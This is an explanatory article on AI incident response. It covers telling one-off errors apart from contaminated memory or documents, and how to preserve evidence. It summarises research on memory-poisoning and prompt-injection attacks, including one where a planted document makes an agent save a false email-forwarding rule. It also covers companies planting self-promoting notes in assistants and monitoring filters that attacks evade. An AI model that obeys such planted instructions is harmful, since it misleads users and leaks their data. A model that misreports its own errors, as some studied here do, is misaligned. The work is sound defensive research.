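# Telling an isolated AI error from contaminated context: how responders decide and what they disclose

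## What an AI system carries from one interaction to the next

An AI assistant answers using what its model learned in training and the text that the surrounding software supplies with each question. Some of that text disappears when the conversation ends, but the rest stays in storage and can be used again in other conversations, with other people. When the assistant gives a bad answer, the staff who run it therefore have to find out whether it failed once or whether stored text is affecting many answers.

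In an invented example, a retailer accepts returns for 30 days. Its support assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that writes text one word or word-piece at a time). On 17 March a customer complains that the assistant promised her 90 days. The staff who read the complaint do not know that someone altered a help article on 3 March to say 90 days. Between the alteration and the complaint, the assistant handled 40,000 interactions, and the software fetched that article in 1,200 of them. The staff cannot tell from the wording of the wrong answer whether it is the only one or one of hundreds.

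### Context and session

A model's context is all the text it works from when it produces an answer. For the retailer's assistant, that means the company's standing instructions, the customer's messages so far, any help articles the software has looked up and perhaps some notes about the customer. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that nothing in the text's structure separates instructions from data, and that a model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from.

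Google's *Introduction to Conversational Context*, a guide for programmers who build assistants, defines a session as a single ongoing interaction between a user and the system, including its messages and actions in chronological order. Each of the retailer's 40,000 interactions is one session. Temporary data, such as the items in a shopping cart, lasts until the session ends, and the next session starts with only what the software restores.

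What the software puts back is persistent context: stored text that can enter the context of later interactions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems that keep such material, explain why a full reset is so convenient. If nothing crosses from one task to the next, a designer has only the present request and the present actions to check. Once something does cross, the fault may lie in a sentence stored weeks ago, and no amount of filtering today's request will remove it. (Their own term, persistent state, is wider. It takes in permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments, which can cause trouble without any stored sentence being false.)

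### The stores that outlast a session

Many assistants keep notes about their users. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, defines memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. A memory entry is one stored item, for instance that a customer prefers store credit. Writers also use "memory" for information that does not last. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of assistants that answer questions about digital building models, distinguishes long-term memory from working memory, which covers the current request, and short-term memory, which covers the current conversation. Only long-term memory can carry an error into another session.

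An entry in the store may be something no person wrote. Dash and colleagues count four ways the system creates one: it follows an explicit instruction, applies a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant, condenses a long conversation, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first, the model's own judgement shapes what is stored.

A note about one customer should reach only that customer, which depends on how the system is configured. According to Google Cloud, a value stored with Google's toolkit lasts for one session by default. A programmer can add one prefix to the value's name to make it available in all of that user's sessions, or a different prefix to make it available in every session of every user. Shared storage can also expose entries to other users by mistake. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with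 synthetic users in which a search of a shared store returned entries belonging to someone else. Either partitioning the store or checking who owned each entry prevented this.

The retailer's help articles sit in a shared knowledge base, a collection of documents that the assistant consults for everyone. Retrieval selects stored documents or memory entries and puts them into the context, often by comparing their meaning with the question's. The altered article can reach any of the retailer's customers, but it enters a session only when retrieval selects it, which happened in 1,200 of 40,000 cases (3 per cent). Those 1,200 are the exposed interactions, whose context included the altered text. The affected interactions, in which that text made an answer or an action wrong, may be far fewer, since some of those customers will have wanted only the returns address. If a software company runs the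 same assistant for many retailers and gives each its own collection, the damage is limited to one customer organisation.

A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Instruction files serve a similar purpose for assistants that run on a user's machine, and some reach many more people than others. For its programming assistant Claude Code, Anthropic provides one file that covers everyone in an organisation and that individual users cannot exclude, another that a project team shares, and a personal one that applies to a single user across all projects. The assistant loads these files when a session starts, whatever the question, so a wrong line in the organisation-wide file would expose practically every session, compared with 3 per cent for the help article. The assistant can still answer correctly in some of those sessions. Anthropic describes the files as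 context, not enforced configuration, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software replaces the older messages with a summary. The summary normally stays with that conversation, or with one customer's case as it passes between support staff, but it can reach other conversations if the system saves it to memory. The summary may keep a false statement but omit the passage it came from. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for stored text that summarising has transformed and that the system later reuses. Ding and colleagues note that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because retrieval ranks it higher.

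The last kind of store is the response cache, which keeps finished answers and returns them without running the model when someone asks the same question again, or one close enough. A cached answer may therefore reach a customer without entering any context. Caches still belong with the other stores because they also carry mistakes from one session into another, and can keep doing so after the original cause has gone. If the retailer had corrected its article on 18 March, a cache could have kept returning "90 days" until its entries expired. A cache shared by all users can repeat the mistake to anyone, while one kept separately for each user repeats it only to that user.

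### Causes of the same wrong answer

The altered article is one possible cause of the complaint, and the staff have to weigh it against others that would have produced the same words.

The model may simply have made a mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question, with the same context, can therefore get a right answer many times and then a wrong one. A hallucination is a statement that a model produces with no support in its context or in fact. "90 days" would be a hallucination if every article in the context gave 30, but not if the context included the altered article, because the assistant would then have repeated a wrong source accurately. A random mistake is an isolated error, a bad output whose cause ended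 with the interaction in which it occurred. Similar mistakes will still occur in other interactions, independently of one another, at the system's background error rate (how often it gets that kind of question wrong when its context is clean).

Hostile text confined to one session also produces an isolated error. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide for security teams, defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's input to bypass its safeguards or change its behaviour. The injection is indirect when it comes through outside data that the model consults. A customer who wanted a written promise of 90 days might have typed instructions meant to extract one, but the next customer would have started with a clean context.

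Contaminated context is persistent context that holds false or hostile text capable of spoiling later outputs, whether the text was planted or got there by accident. It takes less effort to sustain than a one-session attack. Dash and colleagues observe that prompt injection needs the hostile text to be present every time, while a poisoned memory needs only one successful write.

The remaining possibility is a service-wide fault, a defect in the model, its settings or its serving software that affects many interactions without any contaminated text. Anthropic's postmortem describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31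 August. Roughly 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so an affected user would have seen one poor answer after another while a colleague saw none. A bad entry in that user's memory would produce much the same pattern.

| Cause | How it would produce "90 days" | Whom it can reach | When it stops |
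|---|---|---|---|
| Random model error | An unlucky draw, with a correct article in the context | One interaction, though similar errors recur independently | With the interaction |
| Hostile text confined to one session | Instructions that a customer typed or pasted in | The session that contained them | With the session |
| Contaminated context, planted | Someone changed the article on purpose | Whomever the store serves: one user, one customer organisation or everyone | When staff remove the text and every copy of it |
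| Contaminated context, accidental | An editor pasted in the terms of a holiday promotion | Whomever the store serves, as above | When staff remove the text and every copy of it |
| Service-wide fault | A defect in the model, its settings or its serving software | Any user whose request meets the defect, whatever text the system has stored | When engineers repair the defect |

An isolated error in the table may be an innocent mistake, such as the model getting a number wrong, or the result of an attack, such as the customer extracting a false promise. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks as well as answering), divides outside threats by whether they take effect within a single request or across requests, and it includes attacks of both kinds. Responders who find that nothing harmful remains in storage know how far the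 error could spread, but they still have to find out whether somebody caused it deliberately and, if so, whether that person will try again.

Context can become contaminated without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant shared by several people. One user asks for a count of last year's patients and correctly gets 0. Another asks the same question, explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The assistant saves her explanation in the shared store. A third user then asks the original question and gets 2, which is wrong for him. The saved explanation was accurate for her question, but the assistant wrongly applied it to his.

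The researchers ran later users' tasks with and without such harmless conventions in the shared store. The conventions changed the results in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset, and often the user would have seen only a wrong answer with no warning. This shows that the mechanism works readily, but the rates don't measure how often it happens in service, because Yang and colleagues wrote the conventions by hand so that reuse could cause errors, kept only tasks that the assistant got right from a clean store, and used a single 2024 model, GPT-4o.

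Responders can rarely tell from a stored text alone whether someone planted it. An article changed to say 90 days reads the same whether the change was sabotage or an editor's mistake. Telling the two apart requires provenance, the record of where the text came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Dash and colleagues find that current agent memories have no robust mechanism for tracking provenance.

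The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. The first reports to Anthropic, in early August, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month, when reports had become more frequent and persistent. The retailer has even less evidence, because a customer who believes a wrong refund window has no reason to complain until a return fails. Someone who bought a coat on 3 March and was told she had 90 days to return it would not discover the mistake until after 2 April. By 17 March, the retailer could have given the same false answer to hundreds of people and received only one complaint.

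## How contaminated memory and documents cause repeated errors

The altered help article produced a wrong answer only when someone had saved the false text, the text had stayed in the knowledge base, a customer's question had led the software to retrieve it, and the model had relied on it. If any of these did not happen, the customer got a correct answer and the conversation looked normal.

A note in an assistant's memory goes through the same stages. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured writing, retrieval and use for an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. A user asks an assistant to read a document containing hostile text, which causes the assistant to store a false note about that user. The note then steers a later conversation in which the document no longer appears. Storage needs separate attention because a text can fade, change or be copied before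 it does harm.

### How a bad text gets in

A help article changes when someone with editing rights saves a new version. Software usually selects what to keep in memory, and its selections vary widely.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs, each made up of a false note and a document such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. When the model itself saved the notes, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of those about the user, such as preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 per cent. For notes meant to change later actions, such as how the assistant handles files, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent and Sonnet only 6.5 per cent. When a separate program chose what to save instead, GPT-5.5's rate for notes about the user fell to 75.0 per cent.

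The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, this confirms that products people use have the weakness, but not how often attacks in general would succeed.

A model that saves its own notes may leave a visible memory command in the conversation record. A separate memory program runs on its own schedule, so the conversation where the error began may not show that anything was saved.

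Dash and colleagues tested how the design of an agent's memory affects whether it stores hostile content. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. On average, HERMES stored the hostile content in 66.67 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25 per cent. The gap was widest for falsehoods phrased as ordinary facts, with no instruction to remember anything. HERMES stored 64.5 per cent of these and OpenClaw 8.33 per cent. HERMES has a looser rule about what to keep. Stored falsehoods of this kind are also hard to find later because they contain no suspicious wording to search for. The rates might differ with another model, and some of the tests gave the agent the hostile text directly instead of having it fetch an email or web page.

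In an earlier attack, MINJA, the attacker sends an agent messages that lead it to carry out a harmful procedure and save it for reuse. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider this impractical against a personal assistant, because the attacker would need the victim's account. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, point to workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole team, where any member's message can affect the answers others get. Researchers later used MINJA to test methods for auditing memories, including MemAudit.

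Companies have started planting favourable notes about themselves in AI assistants' memory as a form of marketing. For *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published in February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts written to plant such notes. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Typically, a web page had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Anyone can download ready-made code for these buttons.

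Microsoft did not show that these prompts affected any user. It counted different prompts, not how many people clicked or how many notes an assistant stored. Its demonstration of a stored note used a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The company adds that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The findings are good evidence that ordinary businesses try to contaminate memory, but they don't establish how often those attempts work.

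An agent that stores its own work for reuse will also store some of its mistakes, even without an attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, a 2025 study, argues that faulty records are unavoidable in many cases, even when people inspect what the agent does. The study tested AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path, with memories of correct plans and with memories of its own imperfect plans. The agent's performance dropped as soon as it used memories of its own plans.

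A document can become false without anyone editing it. Suppose the retailer shortened its return period from 90 days to 30 but forgot to update an old article that lists the 90-day period. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) use the title of their paper, *Stale-Document Poisoning*, as the name for cases where an outdated source turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. A search for recent edits to the article would find nothing, because only the policy changed.

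### What happens to it in storage

How long an error survives depends partly on how the memory is organised. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured this with 144 dialogues of 15 turns each, planting one false statement in the assistant's answer at the third turn. Such an error can come back because the assistant saves it, or because the user believes it and asks a follow-up question that assumes it is true. The researchers therefore ran every dialogue in four versions, with the error placed in memory, in the next question, in both or in neither. They defined the total effect as the share of answers containing the error when it was in both, minus the share when it was in neither.

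The error gradually faded when the system rewrote a running record after each turn, but the bad entry stayed when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry. Rewriting the record therefore limits the damage, but it may also erase the wording that caused an earlier answer before anyone looks for it.

Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs three turns after the error. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5 per cent of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2 per cent, and correcting both removed 98.3 per cent. If the assistant had already saved its mistake, an apology to the customer in the chat would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The researchers tested these repairs on one of the study's two models, a small one. They counted only dialogues in which the error reached memory, about 120 for each model. The study covered turns within a single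 dialogue, so it does not show how errors fade over weeks of separate sessions.

*MemDoctor* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the distorted values its researchers put into an agent's memory were still there at the end of the dialogue.

An error in an agent's memory can also spread to new entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates two easily confused processes. In propagation, an existing error affects what the agent does. In reproduction, the agent draws a lesson from that behaviour and stores it, which copies the error into a new entry.

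*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such copies come back. The researchers built 155 long sequences of tasks, such as banking or travel jobs, and in most runs added one hostile instruction to something the agent read during the first task. Every later task started with a fresh context, so the instruction could reach it only through memory. They tested five memory systems this way. In 18 to 40 per cent of the later tasks where the instruction came back, depending on the system, it appeared in an entry that had not contained it after the first write, usually alongside the original. This happened even though the researchers excluded retrieved text from what each session saved. An agent can create a copy by acting on the instruction and then recording what it did. A later write can also add the instruction to a previously harmless entry.

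At the retailer, a summary in one customer's file might include the line "told customer she has until 1 June". Correcting the help article wouldn't change that line, so the assistant could repeat the wrong date from the summary the next time she wrote in.

### Which questions bring it back

AI systems usually retrieve stored text by meaning, so a falsehood comes back when someone asks about its subject. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate program picked the relevant memories for each new conversation. It retrieved a false note in 90 to 98 per cent of conversations on a related subject and in 3 to 18 per cent of those on an unrelated one. A false note about how a user wants invoices sent can go unnoticed for months if she asks only about recipes and train times.

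Some attackers aim for this delay. Wang and colleagues note that MINJA needs a separate poisoned text for each question it targets, and they designed their own attack to stay dormant until a chosen phrase appears. A spot check with a few ordinary questions would not reveal either attack.

HERMES loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whatever the user asks, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it. After each successful write to memory, Dash and colleagues made a related request in a new session. The planted content affected the answer in 64.7 per cent of cases on HERMES and 17.4 per cent on OpenClaw.

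*MemoryDojo* shows how much the stages can differ. The figures below come from runs that used GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks from a single field, and a hostile instruction that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the instruction reached storage | Later tasks in which it came back | Tasks in which the agent obeyed it, once it came back | All later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Runs in which the agent obeyed it at least once |
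|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the full instruction, but its search returned short facts derived from the session that didn't include it. Finding a false text in storage therefore doesn't prove that it was in the model's context when the model gave a particular answer. Proving that requires a record of what the system retrieved at the time, which many systems never save.

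Harmless entries compete with the bad one for a place in the context. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran further tests with tasks from several fields, and in some tests they first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. All five systems then retrieved the hostile instruction less often. Letta retrieved it in 8 per cent of later tasks, down from 56 per cent, and the agent never obeyed it. A bad entry may therefore go unnoticed for longer in an assistant with a long history than in a new one.

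The retailer's altered article also competes with other articles for retrieval. If a second article still lists 30 days, the wording of a customer's question may determine whether the system retrieves that article, the altered one, or both.

### Whether the model acts on it

The model may ignore a false text even after it is retrieved. In the *MemoryDojo* table, the agent obeyed the instruction in such a text in about a quarter or fewer of the tasks where it was retrieved. When the researchers had another model refine the wording for each memory system, the proportion rose to between 29 and 64 per cent.

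Pulipaka and colleagues found that a false note about a user's preferences or beliefs, once retrieved, changed the conversation in 42 to 85 per cent of cases when the subject was related to the note and in no more than 6 per cent when it was not. They suggest that these notes have the most effect when they resemble useful background, such as a customer's stated preference, because the model can follow them while still doing what the user asked.

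Outdated documents have this advantage because they were once true. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the policies of online platforms. They asked a model about each case without any document, kept the questions it answered correctly, and asked those again with an outdated document in the context. With the document, a Llama model got 30 per cent of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37 per cent wrong, in samples of about 50 questions each. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Operators of support assistants often tell the model to rely on company articles, so the higher figures may be closer to the retailer's situation.

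Stronger models are not safe either. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers that it had got right without a document.

Dates on the documents did not help much. The researchers showed four models the same old guidance twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, and the answers changed little. When the text included an explicit end date for the guidance, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points as long as the dates were accurate. That remedy would probably backfire for the retailer, because its false article was the one edited on 3 March and would rank ahead of the older, correct ones.

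Accurate memories can also cause errors, as the shared assistant's saved explanation of "last year" did. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined failed runs by an agent with memory on 76 programming tasks that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The researchers read these runs and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. The agents tended to follow an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task. Such a memory can be entirely accurate, so a responder who checks stored entries only for accuracy could miss the problem.

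A wrong answer sometimes contains evidence of its cause. In *MemDoctor*'s experiment, distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record. Quotation alone proves little, because a correct answer may also quote its source. Asking the model what went wrong helped little. It reported no error in two thirds of these cases when given no feedback, and when given feedback it mostly attributed the error to how it had put the answer together, because the record it had quoted appeared to support the answer.

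Removing a bad entry can cause new errors. *StateWise* (2026) compared results on 150 tasks when one memory record was correct, corrupted or deleted, with everything else kept the same. Deleting the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. If complaints continue after a clean-up, the missing information may be causing some of them.

### Why the errors look unrelated

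Because a false note is not always retrieved or acted on, the errors it causes are easy to mistake for ordinary ones. Suppose a user's assistant holds one false note, and 3 of her next 100 questions concern its subject. Pulipaka and colleagues found that with GPT-5.5, the system retrieved the note for 92 per cent of related questions, and the model acted on it in 54 per cent of those cases. In their tests, the model never acted on the note for unrelated questions. These rates would produce about 1.5 wrong answers in 100. A sound assistant might have the same error rate, so someone who reviewed all 100 answers might not notice a problem, even though the user would be misled on about half of the three related questions.

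Errors caused by contaminated memory or documents are frequent within one subject and rare elsewhere, whereas random mistakes would not be expected to cluster around a particular stored text. A responder who sorts complaints by date or customer, as support desks normally do, could miss this pattern.

A low error rate per task can still affect many users over time. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests with a long harmless history, an agent using Memora followed the hostile instruction in only 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 per cent of runs. If each run were a different customer's assistant, nearly half the customers would be affected, most of them only once or twice.

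The errors also become less frequent as a conversation continues. In the dialogues that Xiao and colleagues studied, a planted error raised the share of wrong answers one turn later by 58 percentage points in one model and 64 in the other. Twelve turns later, the difference was down to 4 and 7 points, because the conversation had usually moved on. The error lasted longer in memory, though, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had stopped appearing in normal answers. This kind of fault can therefore seem resolved and then return when someone raises the subject again.

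The retailer might see a wrong answer on 5 March, then several correct ones, then two wrong answers on 9 March to customers who had phrased their questions differently. A colleague who tests the assistant on 17 March by asking "What is your returns policy?" may get the correct article and a correct answer. The customer who complained might have asked how long she had to send back a coat, and that wording might have brought up the altered article.

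## Preserving the evidence before anything is reset

Suppose the retailer's staff find the altered article on the afternoon of 17 March. They will first want to change 90 back to 30. That gives the next customer the right answer, but if the knowledge base overwrites old text, it also destroys the best evidence of what caused the complaint. The staff can no longer show what the assistant had read, or rule out that the model got the number wrong by itself. Wiping an assistant's memory destroys even more evidence, because it deletes the harmless entries along with the bad one.

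Delaying the reset can also do harm. The article entered 1,200 interactions in 14 days, or about three to four an hour if they came at an even rate. An hour spent copying evidence would expose perhaps four more customers to a wrong refund window, and the retailer could write to them afterwards. If the assistant were paying out refunds itself or answering questions about medicines, an hour might be too long.

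### What the published guidance recommends

To responders, containment means any step that stops harm from continuing or spreading. In a post on how AI changes incident response, Microsoft recommends "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. Its responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the protections over the next 24 hours, and then repair the underlying cause. The Coalition for Secure AI appears to recommend the opposite, "forensic copies before containment". It wants responders to copy the vector database (the index that retrieval searches by meaning) and even the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

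The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's examples of containment are disabling a feature, applying a content filter and limiting access, and none of these deletes stored text. A team could do any of them in the first few minutes and copy the memory immediately afterwards. The Coalition's table is riskier because it also lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as short-term containment for an assistant with memory. Another line in the table includes an instruction to copy this evidence, but a responder in a hurry who read only the line about resetting and purging would delete it.

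The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks, which give step-by-step procedures for particular attacks, handle this better. For MINJA, the attack that leads an agent to save a harmful procedure, responders suspend access to the poisoned part of the memory and send analysts a snapshot of it. They delete or relabel entries only after the analysts have examined them. For a poisoned document collection, responders temporarily remove the affected item from the search index, review it, and then rebuild the index. Both playbooks leave the formal incident record until last, after the deletion, so a team that follows them needs to make its own copies before deleting anything.

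The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, tells responders in its chapter on direct attacks to collect and preserve logs during the analysis. Its chapter on supply chain attacks, where a component bought or downloaded from elsewhere is already compromised, lists preserving files and logs under post-incident work, after the team has contained the problem, cleaned up and restored the service. One of the containment steps for a model developed in-house is to remove its container, the packaged environment in which it runs. A team that followed that chapter in order might discard the container before copying its contents.

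Containment can itself cause harm. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) warns that stopping an agent can corrupt the work of systems that depend on it, and that isolating a vector database can take down a live service. Saul leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, and describes improvised containment that did more damage than the attacker. The slides give no cases or counts, so this is a practitioner's judgement. Saul proposes deciding beforehand, for each component, how staff can isolate it, how that would harm the business and who may accept that harm.

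### Copying, restricting, then cleaning

This advice supports copying the stores first, then restricting the suspect text in a way that staff can undo, and cleaning up last. If the harm is serious and copying is slow, staff can restrict the text before copying, provided that the restriction changes nothing in storage, but deletion still comes last.

The copy should cover every store that could have supplied the wrong answer. For the retailer, that means the article and its revision history, the search index, the customer's memory entries, any conversation summaries, the response cache and the system prompt. Responders should suspend automatic deletion before they start copying, then copy short-lived material first. Cache entries expire, logging systems delete old records on a schedule, and a memory that the software rewrites after each turn can lose its original wording within one conversation.

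The search index needs to be copied separately because it can differ from the articles. If the software updates the index nightly, retrieval may keep returning the old text for hours after an editor corrects the page. OWASP also advises taking a snapshot of the model if it continues to learn from use, since a later version may behave differently.

Responders should leave the live assistant alone until they have copied the evidence. A test question can create a memory entry or a cached answer, which adds the tester's own words to the evidence.

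The copies belong in storage that nobody can alter, with a record of who made each one and when. They should also be out of reach of any AI system, because hostile text can still manipulate a system that reads a copy. If staff paste the text into an incident ticket that an internal assistant can search, they contaminate a second store. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target the AI tools responders use to analyse evidence, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment.

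Restricting the text means keeping it out of new answers without deleting it. The retailer could remove the article from the search index but leave it in the knowledge base, turn off the cache for questions about returns, or pass those questions to human staff. If the retailer suspected a memory entry, it could block retrieval of that entry and stop the assistant from saving new ones, since a later session might copy the error into another entry. A standing instruction file is harder to isolate because the software loads it every time, but the operator can switch to the last version known to be good and save the suspect one.

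Staff should write down the exact time of each restriction, because the assistant works with different material from then on. Wrong answers at 15:10 and 15:20 may have different causes if a restriction took effect between them. Withdrawing the altered article could also bring an outdated one to the top of the search results, or leave the assistant with no article on refunds.

Cleaning means correcting or deleting the contaminated text and any summaries, cached answers and index entries derived from it. Restoring the entire memory to an earlier date is more drastic because it also discards good entries. The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to rebuild the index from checked documents and then try to reproduce the original attack. Since one correct answer proves little, Microsoft recommends monitoring the system under varied conditions after each stage of the repair.

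### The records and the questions they answer

A copy made on 17 March preserves what was in the stores that day. To explain an answer from the day before, responders also need records that the software made when it gave that answer.

| Record | Question it answers | Use in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including all text that the software inserted | What text did the model have in its context? | If "90 days" is there, the model repeated a bad source; if not, it may have made the number up |
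| Full output | What exactly did the assistant tell the customer? | Whether it promised 90 days or only mentioned them |
| Model version and settings | Had the model or its configuration changed? | Whether the errors began with a software update or with the edit of 3 March |
| Identifiers and versions of the retrieved documents | Which documents did the software fetch, and what did they say at the time? | Whether the customer's session used the article before or after the edit |
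| Memory contents at that moment | What had the assistant stored that could have influenced the answer? | Whether an old note about this customer also gave a wrong date |
| Memory write history | When did an entry first appear, and which session created or changed it? | Whether a wrong note came from the altered article or existed before 3 March |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What did the assistant do besides answering? | Whether it also approved a late return |
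| Session and user identifiers, with times | Which events belong to the same interaction, and in what order did they happen? | Which of the 40,000 sessions the complaint is about |

With these records, responders can later replay the interaction with and without the suspect text. The Coalition for Secure AI's logging advice covers most of these records and stresses keeping the original output. Because a model's answers vary, a regenerated answer may not match the one the customer saw.

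Two of these records are easy to keep in a useless form. A log that holds only the customer's message lacks the help article, which is the part of the prompt most likely to contain the fault. A document identifier is not enough without a version number, because the retailer's article had the same identifier on 2 March, when it was right, and on 4 March, when it was wrong. The software needs to save either a version number that staff can look up or the retrieved text itself.

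Responders need to preserve more evidence when an AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record whether a person approved a tool call and where the model's output went next, such as a web page, an email template or a database query. A false date that misleads one customer in a chat window could reach thousands if it is in an email template.

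Saul suggests preparing a reference card that links each part of the business to the questions an investigator would ask, the log that holds the answer and the query that retrieves it. Analysts should then practise pulling the evidence. A rehearsal would show the retailer, for instance, that its retrieval and chat logs use different session numbers that nobody can match.

Operators also have good reasons to keep less data. People type private details into chat windows, and OWASP cautions that storing their prompts raises privacy concerns. Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users but leave investigators with less evidence. It urges organisations to reconcile privacy with investigators' needs before an incident.

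How long to keep records depends on how long it usually takes to discover a problem. If the retailer deleted its logs after seven days, by 17 March it would have lost about half of the exposed interactions. Even 30 days would be too short for the customer who bought a coat on 3 March, because the log of her conversation would be deleted before a refused return revealed the mistake.

### When retrieval leaves no trace

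In some systems, the model retrieves stored text by calling a search or memory tool, and the call appears in the log. In others, the surrounding software searches the store and inserts the result into the prompt before the model runs. A log of the model's tool calls doesn't record this second kind of retrieval. OpenClaw's memory searches can therefore appear in such a log, whereas HERMES loads memory automatically, without needing a tool call.

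In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) calls this property retrieval observability and tests how much an investigator can learn from tool calls alone. The study is a single-author preprint from June 2026, and no other laboratory has reproduced its results.

In the basic attack, a planted document led an agent to save a false rule about where to send email. In a later session, the agent followed the rule and sent email to the attacker's address. Leong examined the order of the tool calls in that session without reading their content.

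When the agent could get the false rule only through a logged memory tool, a lookup came before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks across eight sets of tests. That trace disappeared when the software supplied the rule silently. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, a lookup came before the harmful action in all 39 attacks with logged retrieval and in none of the 57 with silent retrieval.

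This contrast is almost true by definition, as Leong acknowledges, because the silent tests put the rule where no logged memory tool could reach it. The silent tests show that an attack can succeed without leaving this trace, but they cannot measure how often real attacks would. The 289 successes also came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and none of the eight sets was large enough on its own to meet the statistical standard Leong set in advance.

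An earlier version of the paper recommended the lookup-then-send pattern as a first filter for attacks. Leong has withdrawn that recommendation, because an agent that looks up a colleague's preferences and then emails her produces the same pattern. In 4,160 runs with 13 models, the pattern would have flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions.

Such rates make the alarm almost useless when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, a filter that caught 98 of the attacks would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be 3.85 per cent, the highest Leong reports for this proportion of attacks. Adding a check for recipients outside the company did not solve the problem. In one test, that check alone flagged all 129 legitimate external emails, and the two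 checks combined still flagged 45 per cent.

The order of events can also mislead someone investigating a single answer. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the false rule arrived silently, the agent looked up harmless facts before sending the email. A responder with only the tool-call log would see a lookup followed by a harmful action and might blame the wrong memory entry. Reading the content of the memory entries avoids this mistake. Leong checked what the agent had saved in 37 attacks where it wrote to memory before sending, and found the attacker's instruction every time. The same save-then-send pattern appeared in two thirds of harmless sessions.

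Operators can close this gap by logging the software's own retrievals as separate events. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, already has event types for retrieval and memory operations. For an individual answer, a saved copy of the full prompt also works, because it includes the inserted text. The retailer's assistant looks up articles before the model runs, so the retailer can count its 1,200 exposed interactions only if it keeps one of these two records.

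### When records are missing or a vendor holds them

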